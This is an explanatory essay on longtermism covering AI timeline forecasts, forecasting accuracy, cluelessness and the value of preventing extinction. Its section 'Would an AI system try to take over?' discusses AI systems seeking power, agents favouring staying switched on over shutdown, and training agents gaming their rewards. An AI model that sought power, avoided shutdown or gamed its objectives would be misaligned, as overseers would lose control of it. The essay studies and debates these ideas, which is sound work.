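| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, interviewer and writer | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | Median 2032 |
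| Toby Ord | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | AI can do all remote work | Median 2045 |

The median is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and it leaves out most of what these forecasters believe. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI soon, yet he gives a 10% chance that it comes after 2050. The single most likely year in his forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI comes by then. Ord gives an 80% chance that it comes between 3 and 100 years from the time of his forecast. He concludes that people should have "broad timelines", spreading their expectations over many years and planning for all of them rather than for one.

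The two dates in the invented example are a crude version of such a spread. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that AI reaches his threshold during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for some later time. The next term is the most likely, but planning for it alone would ignore the 65% chance that AI reaches the threshold earlier or later.

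Ord doubts that the forecasts will converge until the event is almost upon us, so waiting for them to agree would probably leave only the bluntest responses. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he describes transformative AI as likely to be a decade away and lists a similar mistake, treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord also warns officials against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to the mayor of a town beside a volcano who hears that there is a 20% chance of an eruption next year, and carries on as if there will be none because the experts also consider that outcome credible.

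Ord's own plans show how broad timelines affect a slow project. He used to think there was no time to write another book about catastrophic risks, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. But he gives only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes within five years, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value. He also accepts that there is a reason to prefer immediate work, since few people work on AI safety now compared with how many may later. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once these considerations are included.

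This differs considerably from his advice in 2014. Surveys at the time suggested that the main risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended spending about a decade building up people, money and knowledge, followed by more research on specific risks. That decade has passed, so by that schedule the specific research should now be under way. He still thinks that people who work on AI risk do too little work that takes five or more years to produce results, while governments and the rest of society do too little to prepare for the risk arriving early.

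The value of avoiding an AI takeover could also depend on when AI automates AI research. Forethought compares worlds in which this happens by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It guesses that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden early change is more likely to put extreme power in very few hands. It expects the 2045 case to be worse than the 2035 case, largely because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then. But if a researcher could do twice as much to prevent a takeover in the 2027 case, that would easily outweigh the difference in value. Forethought therefore suggests that researchers who can start at once should probably concentrate on the 2027 case, and funders on the 2035 case.

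### Would an AI system try to take over?

Preparing for the right date does little good if the hazard does not exist. One of the main arguments that it does exist concerns AI systems seeking power, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given a well-known version. He argues that by 2070 people will be able to build very capable AI agents, meaning systems that make and carry out plans, and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that agents whose goals match human intentions will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use, and that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people and eventually disempower humanity completely and permanently. That would be an existential catastrophe, whether or not it killed everyone.

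The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Money, computers and freedom from interference, for example, could help a system whether its goal is to make paperclips or to prove theorems. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this idea is far too weak to support the argument's conclusion.

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, because it may also care about what it would have to sacrifice. Thorstad, for example, could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it. An agent that does pursue power may want only a little. Carlsmith's conclusion requires many agents to want so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and argues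 that the leading arguments do not establish it.

One of those arguments appeals to mistakes in training. Researchers rewarded a simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these systems were very simple, and that modern language models understand much more about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

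GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do during weeks of unsupervised work, since a system can describe the right action and still take another. Thorstad says that bad goals may be hard to detect, partly because an agent may have reason to hide them. But he is right that a bucket on the head is a long way from taking over the world, and people who extrapolate from one to the other need to explain why the error would grow that much.

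In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give a more general argument with a theorem. In one of their simple worlds, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. The right-hand room allows more possible futures than the left-hand room, and shutting down allows only one. Each possible state of the world has a reward. Whatever the rewards are, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favour going right as favour shutting down. In this sense, "most" goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that highly capable agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

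Thorstad's first objection is that wanting to stay switched on is very different from wanting to disempower humanity. He then changes the example by replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland offers more possible futures than either room, so by the same theorem most goals favour going there. Either real agents would go there, which gives designers an easy way to make them safe, or they would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, in which case counting possible futures is a poor guide to what agents do.

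Thorstad's last objection is to the swapping of values. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but that does not mean he was lucky to avoid becoming a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes creates many more swaps in which he does something terrible, but does not make him any more likely to do it. That likelihood depends on how his values actually came about, and the same is true for an AI system.

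*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the idea that power is a convergent goal, in response to *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the critique. Tarsney drops several of the special assumptions in the earlier theorems and considers an agent whose final goals are drawn at random. He proves that, on several definitions of power, such an agent is more likely than not to have reason to prefer more power to less. But he also proves that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals, so the result often gives no prediction. It is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which is also the case that most concerns people worried about a takeover.

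Thorstad's example of the old lady calls into question the assumption of random goals, since training is not random. Tarsney treats that as a separate matter. He takes random goals to be what we should expect if we know nothing about an agent. The argument for catastrophe then needs the further premise that developers cannot be confident, before they release a system, that training has removed any tendency to seek power. He says he is unsure whether gaining that confidence will be hard. The two philosophers are therefore closer than they appear, and much of what divides people on this question is how reliably training shapes a system's goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are more pessimistic. In a reply to critics of their work, they maintain that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power, and they call the track record of methods for aligning AI uninspiring.

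This dispute affects how much we should expect a near-term decision to achieve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law requiring outside tests of AI systems would prevent a tenth of all takeovers. If the chance of a takeover is 5%, the law lowers it by half a percentage point. If Thorstad persuades someone that the chance is only 0.5%, they should expect the same law to lower it by 0.05 percentage points. Thorstad argues that the attention governments now give the risk calls for better arguments than people have offered so far, and that this may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes. He does not claim to have shown that the risk is zero.

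### A catastrophe that builds up

A catastrophe from AI might also happen without any system trying to take over. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

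She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed people's trust in what they read and in one another. Household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and society collapses after a blackout it might have survived if it had been healthier.

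Thorstad's objections mostly don't apply to this scenario, because it doesn't depend on an AI system seeking power, but it has other weaknesses. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its chance to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. She also gives no probability for her scenario, so it is hard to say how much preventing it would be worth.

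The two hypotheses call for different near-term decisions. To prevent a sudden takeover, Kasirzadeh recommends central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of the most advanced systems, strict rules for developing them, and emergency plans. To prevent a gradual collapse, she recommends many separate bodies that watch particular parts of society, such as finance or elections, and share what they find. She thinks governments could do both at once.

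Timing also matters differently: a safeguard against a takeover is useless unless it is in force before the takeover happens, on a date nobody knows, while safeguards against a gradual collapse have no such deadline until very late. A law that makes the electricity grid harder to attack could help whether it arrived in 2028 or 2035, though the later it came, the more damage would already have built up elsewhere. It is hard to tell, however, whether any one law has helped. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch for the thresholds beyond which society could no longer recover, but acknowledges that researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a threshold is near.

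## What has to be predicted, and how far ahead

A DNA-screening rule that a government passes next year might stop a pandemic in 2040, but most of the value that longtermists see in stopping it lies thousands or millions of years later. Nobody in the year 1000 could have predicted much about life today. A natural objection is that people today cannot predict such distant effects either, and should leave them out of their decisions.

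Most actions matter less as time passes. If someone persuades a town to plant a wood, a later owner may cut it down, or the council might have planted one anyway. Philosophers call this fading of an action's expected effects "washing out". *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) supposes that an action's intended benefits have a 50% chance of disappearing in each century. After a thousand years, the chance that any are left is about 1 in 1,000. After a billion years, it is one divided by a number about three million digits long.

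### The argument from persistent states

Longtermists reply that an effect can last if it consists in putting the world into a state that lasts. A persistent state is a condition that is likely to continue for a very long time once the world is in it. The argument goes like this:

1. Some states of the world are persistent. Extinction is the clearest case, since nobody would be left to reverse it. Survival may be persistent too, though less so.
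2. The world could enter one of these states soon, for instance through a pandemic in the next twenty years.
3. People can now change the probability that it does.
4. Some persistent states are much better than others.
5. So people can now change the expected value of the far future without knowing in any detail what will happen in it.

This removes the need for a lot of forecasting. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He could think this risk mattered enormously without predicting any particular event in the year 5000.

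But longtermists still have to make two predictions, as one reader pointed out when the argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One is that the catastrophe could happen in the coming years or decades, and that some action would make it less likely. The other is that the world would then stay in the state it had entered. People who work on present-day poverty have to make predictions too, but over shorter periods and with more past cases to learn from. For example, a charity that hands out bednets can check what happened to last year's nets.

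Permanence is sometimes the easier of the two to predict. If everyone dies, humanity will almost certainly stay extinct. It is much harder to say whether a dictatorship or a collapse would be permanent, or how long humanity would last if it avoided both.

Some things can be predicted even when they are far in the future. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a contribution to a debate about long-range forecasting, describes Treisman's proposal that predictability depends mostly on how regular the underlying causes are. His example is the effect of economic development on democracy, which he found easier to forecast in the long run than in the short run. Similarly, someone may have no idea which year a reckless driver will crash, but be fairly sure that he will crash eventually.

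An effect can also avoid washing out without a persistent state, even when nobody can predict the future. Tarsney imagines that the quality of a society's moral values is equally likely to rise or fall in each period. Suppose a reformer raises it from 2 to 3. After a hundred periods it could be almost anything, but its expected level is still one step higher than it would have been. Real societies may not behave like this. The expected gain disappears if bad values tend to improve and good ones to decay, or if another reformer would soon have made the same change.

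### How well experts predict the next few decades

Researchers can test the prediction about the near event, at least roughly, by comparing old forecasts with what happened. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of forecasts from political and economic experts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He and Dan Gardner later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Schwitzgebel and others cite this finding against longtermism. If it meant that experts know nothing about events more than five years away, it would be a serious problem for anyone trying to prevent a pandemic twenty years from now.

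In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, examines the figures behind the claim. Accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed when he first heard the claim, and Tarsney adds that it stayed significantly above chance. The book also had little evidence about longer periods. "Long-term" in its results usually meant three to five years, because only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due and none of the 25-year ones had.

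Muehlhauser also looked for older long-range forecasts to score, but learned little from them. Many were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be to count. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a hesitant one. It was also usually unclear how hard the questions were. In a 2013 study, Fye and colleagues concluded that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser does not find their model of random guessing convincing.

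In Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, which asked mostly about events one to six months away, he found a hint that forecasting skill might fade slowly. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% no more often than chance. "Superforecasters", the generalists with the best records, did much better than chance, and about as well as they did four months before closing. These results don't show whether their skill would extend to forecasts twenty years ahead.

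*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which reached their 25-year end date in 2022. In 1988, 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered similar questions, plus 40 about whether borders would change or regions break away. Eleven of the 34 were nuclear specialists, and nine were specialists in border disputes and secession.

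They scored each forecast by the square of its error. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01. If it does not happen, the score is 0.81. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. They also scored two simple rules: always predicting that nothing will change, and always giving as the probability of change the proportion of cases in which change occurred, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

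| Subject | Years ahead | "No change" rule | True-proportion rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| New nuclear powers | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| New nuclear powers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
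| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts were less accurate further ahead, but even at 25 years they were better than both simple rules. The subject mattered at least as much as the length of time. Nuclear specialists made smaller errors over 25 years than border specialists made over five. On average, nuclear specialists gave a 72% chance of going nuclear within 25 years to countries that did and 9% to countries that did not. Border specialists gave an average of 37% to border changes that happened and 14% to those that did not, and were no better than non-specialists.

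*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the study, suggests that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because the subject is so technical. That is mildly encouraging for biosecurity, which is also technical. But a country that wants a bomb needs large facilities that other governments may notice, whereas a small group with a virus might need only a laboratory.

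Tetlock and colleagues are cautious about their results. They deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and the period turned out to be calm. The samples were small, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. If border forecasts keep getting worse at the same rate as they look further ahead, forecasts for a little over fifty years ahead will be no better than always answering 50%.

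The forecasts that bear most directly on catastrophe are the hardest to learn from. In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists gave an average of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, compared with 13% and 18% from everyone else. The specialists scored better because there was no nuclear war, but a single war would have reversed the result. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether the yearly risk in that period was 5% or a billion times smaller. The absence of war does not rule out a high risk, since even at 5% a year there would have been a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without one.

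### What three years did to the forecasts of 2022

In a more recent test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their answers with what happened on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. All 38 covered about three years or less, so they should have been easier than questions about the next twenty years.

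Specialists and superforecasters both badly underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Specialists had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

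The forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. Because the forecasters underestimated some technologies and overestimated others, making every predicted date earlier would not have corrected their answers.

The forecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that continued the current trend.

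Listening to the forecasters who did best on these questions has not so far settled disputes about extinction, because the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group did much to persuade the other in four months of argument.

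Predicting events five to twenty years ahead is therefore already hard. Experts may know something about that period, but their record of forecasting AI over three years gives little reason to trust a precise date. The lack of a reliable date matters less for safeguards that would work equally well whenever the danger came.

All of these scores measure how well people predict whether or when an event will happen, not how well they predict an action's effect on its chance. Researchers can look for evidence of a screening rule's effect, for example by placing test orders with suppliers before and after the rule changes. But no tournament can directly score a forecast of how much the rule changes the chance of a catastrophe, because we can observe history only with the rule or without it.

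### When nobody knows whether an action helps

Tarsney separates two reasons for doubting that people can improve the far future. They might lack the power to change it, even if they knew everything about the consequences of their actions. Or they might have that power but be unable to tell which actions would help and which would do nothing or make things worse.

The biologist who found that DNA suppliers miss split orders could face the second problem, because would-be attackers can also learn about the gap from her report. Publishing it lowers the risk if officials act quickly, but may raise the risk if they take five years. She could give the report to officials in confidence, but then they would face less public pressure to act.

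Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an action's total effects are good or bad. Greaves distinguishes a simple kind from a complex kind. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to conceive a child on Tuesday or Wednesday. They would have a different child on each day, and either might grow up to start a war, but they have no more reason to fear this of one child than of the other. In this simple case, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, and the couple can ignore them.

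Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Donations that prevent malaria save children's lives, but they also change the size of later populations, which affects economic growth, the climate and the number of animals people eat. Some of these effects are probably good and others bad, and together they may be larger than the benefit to the children. The donor knows too much about these effects to treat them like the difference between Tuesday and Wednesday, but not enough to add them up.

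A bednet charity can measure the lives a donation saves, but those lives are a poor guide to the donation's total effect if its other consequences are much larger and could well be negative. Cluelessness is therefore a problem for anyone who cares about all the consequences of an action, and giving to bednets does not avoid it.

Greaves suggests that people who aim directly at the far future may even have less of a problem. If an action is meant to prevent extinction, its intended effect could be so valuable that the side effects hardly matter. This argument is strongest when the side effects are of a different kind from the intended effect, such as the cost of a screening programme to laboratories. It does not help the biologist, because her report might cause the pandemic she wants to prevent, so a larger future increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

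One response is to allow a range of probabilities, which philosophers call an imprecise probability, instead of insisting on an exact one. Suppose the biologist's report will either lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 or raise it by the same amount. If the chance that it helps is 60%, publishing lowers the risk by 0.2 in 10,000 on average. But if her evidence supports anything from 40% to 70%, the expected effect could be anything from an increase of 0.2 in 10,000 to a reduction of 0.4 in 10,000.

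Imprecise probabilities need a new rule for making decisions. One popular rule forbids an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. The biologist may then publish or not, since publishing is better at 70% and worse at 40%. Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that, under this rule, people who take the far future seriously may be unable to say that a malaria charity is better than one that grants wishes to sick children. His conclusion depends on the width of the range as well as on the rule. If the biologist could show that her report had at least a 51% chance of helping, the rule would require her to publish. Tarsney sets the problem aside by assuming that people can assign an exact probability to every relevant possibility.

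Even to give a range, people have to know what might happen. A panel of scientists who met in 1900 to list the ways humanity could destroy itself would not have thought of engineered viruses. The biologist can reserve some probability for events that nobody has imagined, but she can't say whether they would make publishing better or worse. Perhaps good and bad surprises are equally likely and cancel out, as in the simple case, but nobody can check this. The possibility of surprises is still a reason to prefer actions that people can undo. Publishing a report can't be undone once attackers have read it, whereas a government can repeal a screening rule that turns out to do harm.

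### Would extinction be good for dolphins?

Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably say whether human extinction would make the world better or worse over the next billion years, though most people take the answer for granted. To show how easy it is to argue either way, he presents two arguments whose conclusions he does not ask anyone to accept.

His dolphin argument assumes that humanity is almost certain to destroy itself within 10,000 years. He thinks such self-destruction might explain why nobody has seen signs of other technological civilisations. If people die out peacefully now, for example by having no more children, they leave the planet in good condition for dolphins and other animals, whereas dying in a later catastrophe may ruin it.

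Let X be the value of one year on an Earth with humans and other thriving species. Schwitzgebel supposes that a year without humans is worth X/100, and that a year on an Earth damaged by humanity's self-destruction is worth X/200. Over a billion years, the totals are roughly

humans stay: 10,000 × X + 1,000,000,000 × X/200 ≈ 5 million X

humans leave now: 1,000,000,000 × X/100 = 10 million X

So leaving now is about twice as good, even though humans contribute 99% of the value of any year in which they are alive. The 10,000 human years hardly affect the result, since they add only 10,000 X. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that self-destruction would halve the value of everything afterwards. Without that damage, staying would be slightly better.

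The result also depends on treating humanity's end as almost certain. If each year is worth X and humanity had a 1% chance of lasting the whole billion years, staying would be worth about 15 million X, while leaving would still be worth 10 million X. A chance of about 0.5% would make the options equal.

Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and answers that if humans left, a gentler intelligent species might evolve, perhaps from dolphins or bonobos, and might last longer than people would. If that too has a 1% chance, and the new species is as valuable as humanity for nearly the whole period, leaving is worth about 20 million X and is again the better option. The decision then depends on which of two small probabilities is larger. Human civilisation, unlike the hypothetical one, already exists and can be studied, which gives some reason to favour humanity, but there isn't much evidence for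 either probability.

### Would a nuclear war make people more careful?

His other argument starts from the longtermist complaint that people don't take existential risk seriously. A nuclear war would probably teach them to. Suppose it had a 5% chance of killing everyone, but that the survivors were then more careful for 10,000 years, so that the risk of extinction fell from 2% to 1.9% per century. The chance of surviving all hundred centuries would be

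without the war: 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 13.3%

with the war: 0.95 × 0.981¹⁰⁰ = 14.0%

On these numbers, a nuclear war would slightly improve humanity's prospects, because a tiny reduction in risk, repeated a hundred times, outweighs a large one-time risk. The same arithmetic could justify almost any disaster if people learned a lasting lesson from it.

The argument's weak point is how long the lesson would have to last. On Schwitzgebel's figures, the survivors would have to stay more careful for about 5,000 years just to make up for the 5% chance that the war killed everyone. If the lesson lowered the risk only to 1.96% per century, the war would make survival less likely even over the full 10,000 years. War might also leave people poorer, more hostile to each other and more heavily armed, which would raise later risk. And a government that wanted to teach people caution could try other ways, most of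 which carry no risk of killing everyone.

These replies show that the war is a bad bet on the evidence people have. They don't quite answer Schwitzgebel, who objects to telling a plausible story about the distant future and attaching numbers to it. He says that people probably choose between such stories according to what pleases them, and that the claim that funding research on existential risk would be best for the world in a billion years is no more plausible than the claim that a catastrophe would be.

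### How evenly balanced is the doubt?

To reach that conclusion, he needs the chances to be more than roughly equal. If extinction had a 50.1% chance of making the next billion years worse and a 49.9% chance of making them better by the same amount, the small difference could still dominate the decision because the stakes would be so large. He therefore suggests either treating the chances as exactly equal for every possible size of effect or accepting that expected value is no use for questions like this.

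Exact equality is hard to defend. It makes sense for the couple choosing between Tuesday and Wednesday, because everything they know applies equally to both days. But people know that extinction would end the one species known to write books and build telescopes, while they can only conjecture about a species that might replace it. Schwitzgebel himself accepts that destroying the whole planet would probably make the next billion years worse, so he agrees that people can sometimes judge whether an effect that far ahead is good or bad.

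His other suggestion is stronger. If people cannot give reasonable probabilities for humanity lasting a billion years or for a dolphin civilisation, expected value may give no guidance. Extinction could still be harmful, but anyone who wants to prevent it would need a reason that does not depend on the next billion years.

### Effects too small to count

Schwitzgebel also argues that even if an action improves the distant future on average, the improvement is too small to matter. In an election with ten million voters, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. He thinks any action today must have a far smaller chance of leading to a trillion extra good lives a billion years from now, because so many people could undo its effects in the meantime. If success required just twelve independent events, each with a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of success would be 1 in a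 trillion.

This argument is persuasive about most actions, which have to keep producing their intended effect. Preventing extinction is different, because later people only have to survive, not remember or agree with whoever prevented it. Schwitzgebel allows for this by supposing a 1% chance that humanity, if it gets through the next 10,000 years, reduces existential risk to 1% per million years. The chance of lasting a billion years is then about 1 in 2.3 million.

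Even after this severe discount, the expected benefit can be large if enough lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's guess about work on AI safety implies that spending $100 on it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a trillion. With Schwitzgebel's discount applied, that $100 would still save over 400,000 lives on average if 10²⁴ lives were at stake beyond the billion-year mark, but practically none if only a trillion were. Schwitzgebel replies that the more lives someone promises, the less confident people should be that the promise will come true. Tarsney concludes from his own models that, on some plausible views of the facts, the case for longtermism depends heavily on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, which reasonable people may refuse to act on.

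Another of Schwitzgebel's arguments would apply even if all the forecasts were excellent. If the universe lasts for ever, every action may have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones, so their total value is undefined. Even a 0.1% chance of this makes the action's expected value undefined. Anyone who judges actions by adding up all their consequences could then no longer say that giving a million dollars to charity was better than using it to burn down a neighbour's house. This is a real problem for that method, but it applies to distributing bednets as much as to work on extinction. Longtermists could avoid it by ignoring everything after the heat death of the universe. Schwitzgebel replies that if ignorance justifies a limit there, it might also justify a much earlier one.

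### Looking a thousand years ahead

He favours a limit somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now. He accepts that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over the next thousand years, and his figures are consistent with this. They give humanity an 82% chance of surviving ten centuries without the war and a 78% chance with it. No dolphin civilisation could appear in that time without human help. He also supports much of what longtermists recommend in practice, such as taking the risks from AI seriously.

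Predicting the effects of an action even a thousand years ahead is hard. He asks readers to imagine a medieval scholar trying to work out the long-term effects of a new farming method or of the reunification of China under the Song dynasty. But someone who wants to prevent extinction has an easier task, because it takes little foresight to know that extinction would rule out ten more centuries of human life.

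A thousand-year limit still leaves longtermists about nine centuries beyond the first hundred years, but far fewer people to multiply by. With 10 billion people living in each century, a thousand years contain 100 billion lives. If $100 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of losing them by 1 in a trillion, it saves 0.1 lives on average, four times as many as bednets do. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for the Spaceguard Survey, $100 spent on tracking asteroids would save 0.00005 lives, one five-hundredth as many as bednets. The nearer limit also makes the case for AI work depend much more on whether the guess about its influence is right, because bednets save more lives if the true figure is a tenth of the guess.

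## What human extinction rules out

If every human being dies and leaves no descendants, there will never be another human life. Nobody will raise a child, write a song or cure a disease, and nobody will be there to rebuild. This prediction is safer than most about the far future because it follows almost entirely from what extinction means, not from any forecast of politics, technology or population.

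Human extinction is only "almost" permanent because something else could conceivably bring people back, such as a machine that had kept records of human DNA, but nature would not. In a discussion of Grilo's *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt says that other species, too, are essentially gone for good once they die out, though new variety may build up over millions of years. Grilo doesn't suggest otherwise in his reply. He says that saving a species for ever would be very hard, and that he doesn't see how it would permanently increase well-being.

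Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. By this definition, the human future would continue if people slowly evolved into something else or moved their minds into computers.

### When some people survive

The human population can recover from a pandemic only if some people survive. If a pandemic killed 99% of the world's eight billion people, the 80 million survivors could grow back to eight billion in about 460 years at 1% annual growth, or about 4,600 years at 0.1%. Both are short compared with the half a million to six million years that Greaves and MacAskill cite as the average lifespan of a mammal species.

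Survivors of a collapse might never recover. They could be too scattered to keep modern skills alive, and they would have to manage without the coal, oil and ores that people have already dug up. The review *Extinction of the human species* distinguishes extinction from an irrecoverable collapse, which leaves survivors, and from global catastrophes in general, only some of which would kill everyone. Calling a collapse irrecoverable requires predicting that the survivors and their descendants will fail to recover for thousands of years, a prediction that isn't needed for extinction because nobody survives.

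### How a replacement would change the loss

People often confuse this safe claim with a stronger one, that nothing of comparable worth would take humanity's place. Greaves and MacAskill call the non-existence of humanity "a persistent state par excellence" and say that humanity has a minuscule chance of evolving again. They are surely right about *Homo sapiens*, but some other intelligent species might evolve and, as Greaves accepts, it might do just as well.

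The value of avoidance is A − H, the expected value of the future without the catastrophe minus its value with it, and the earlier pandemic example set H at zero. Let r be the chance that a replacement appears after extinction, and w the value it would add, as a fraction of A. Then

H = r × w × A

loss from extinction = A × (1 − r × w)

If a replacement has a 50% chance of appearing and would be half as valuable as humanity's future, extinction still loses 75% of A. Even a replacement that was certain to appear would leave half the loss if it were only half as valuable. To remove 99% of the loss, someone would have to be at least 99% sure of a replacement that was fully as good, or nearly certain of one almost as good. (If w were greater than 1, extinction could even be a gain, as in Schwitzgebel's story about dolphins.)

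Only value that would not have existed if humanity had survived counts toward w. If a species of intelligent crows would have flourished alongside people anyway, its flourishing after human extinction does not offset any of the loss.

### Another intelligent species on Earth

Vasco Grilo thinks human extinction would very probably not be an existential catastrophe unless advanced AI caused it. In his comments on Greaves's paper, he imagines a repeat of the last mass extinction, which followed the impact of an asteroid 10 to 15 km across 66 million years ago, and supposes that it kills every human being. He puts the chance that no intelligent, sentient species evolves in time to replace humanity at 0.0513%, or about 1 in 2,000. He gets there as follows:

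1. It took 66 million years to get from the last mass extinction to human beings. He takes this as the average wait for an intelligent species if no similar disaster interrupts.
2. He also takes 66 million years as the average time until the next such disaster. The new species and the next disaster are then equally likely to come first, so he doubles the average wait to 132 million years.
3. He assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years.
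4. He treats the new species as equally likely to appear in any year, which gives an exponential distribution. The chance of waiting longer than time t, when the average wait is m, is then e^(−t/m). Here that is e^(−1,000/132), or 0.0513%.

Doubling the average wait in the second step is a mistake on his own assumptions, though it errs on the side of caution. The exponential distribution assumes that the new species is equally likely to appear in any year. Evolution would then never get closer to producing it, so a disaster could not set it back. The average wait would stay at 66 million years, and the chance of no replacement would fall to about 1 in 4 million. But evolution does build on what came before, so the exponential distribution is itself doubtful.

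The first step is the weakest because it relies on a single case, which we were bound to observe. People can ask how long intelligence takes to evolve only on a planet where it has evolved. If it usually took 100 billion years, a few lucky planets would still produce it early, and their inhabitants would look back on a history much like ours. Human intelligence may also have been an accident. On one theory, it grew mainly because it attracted mates, which might not happen in another species.

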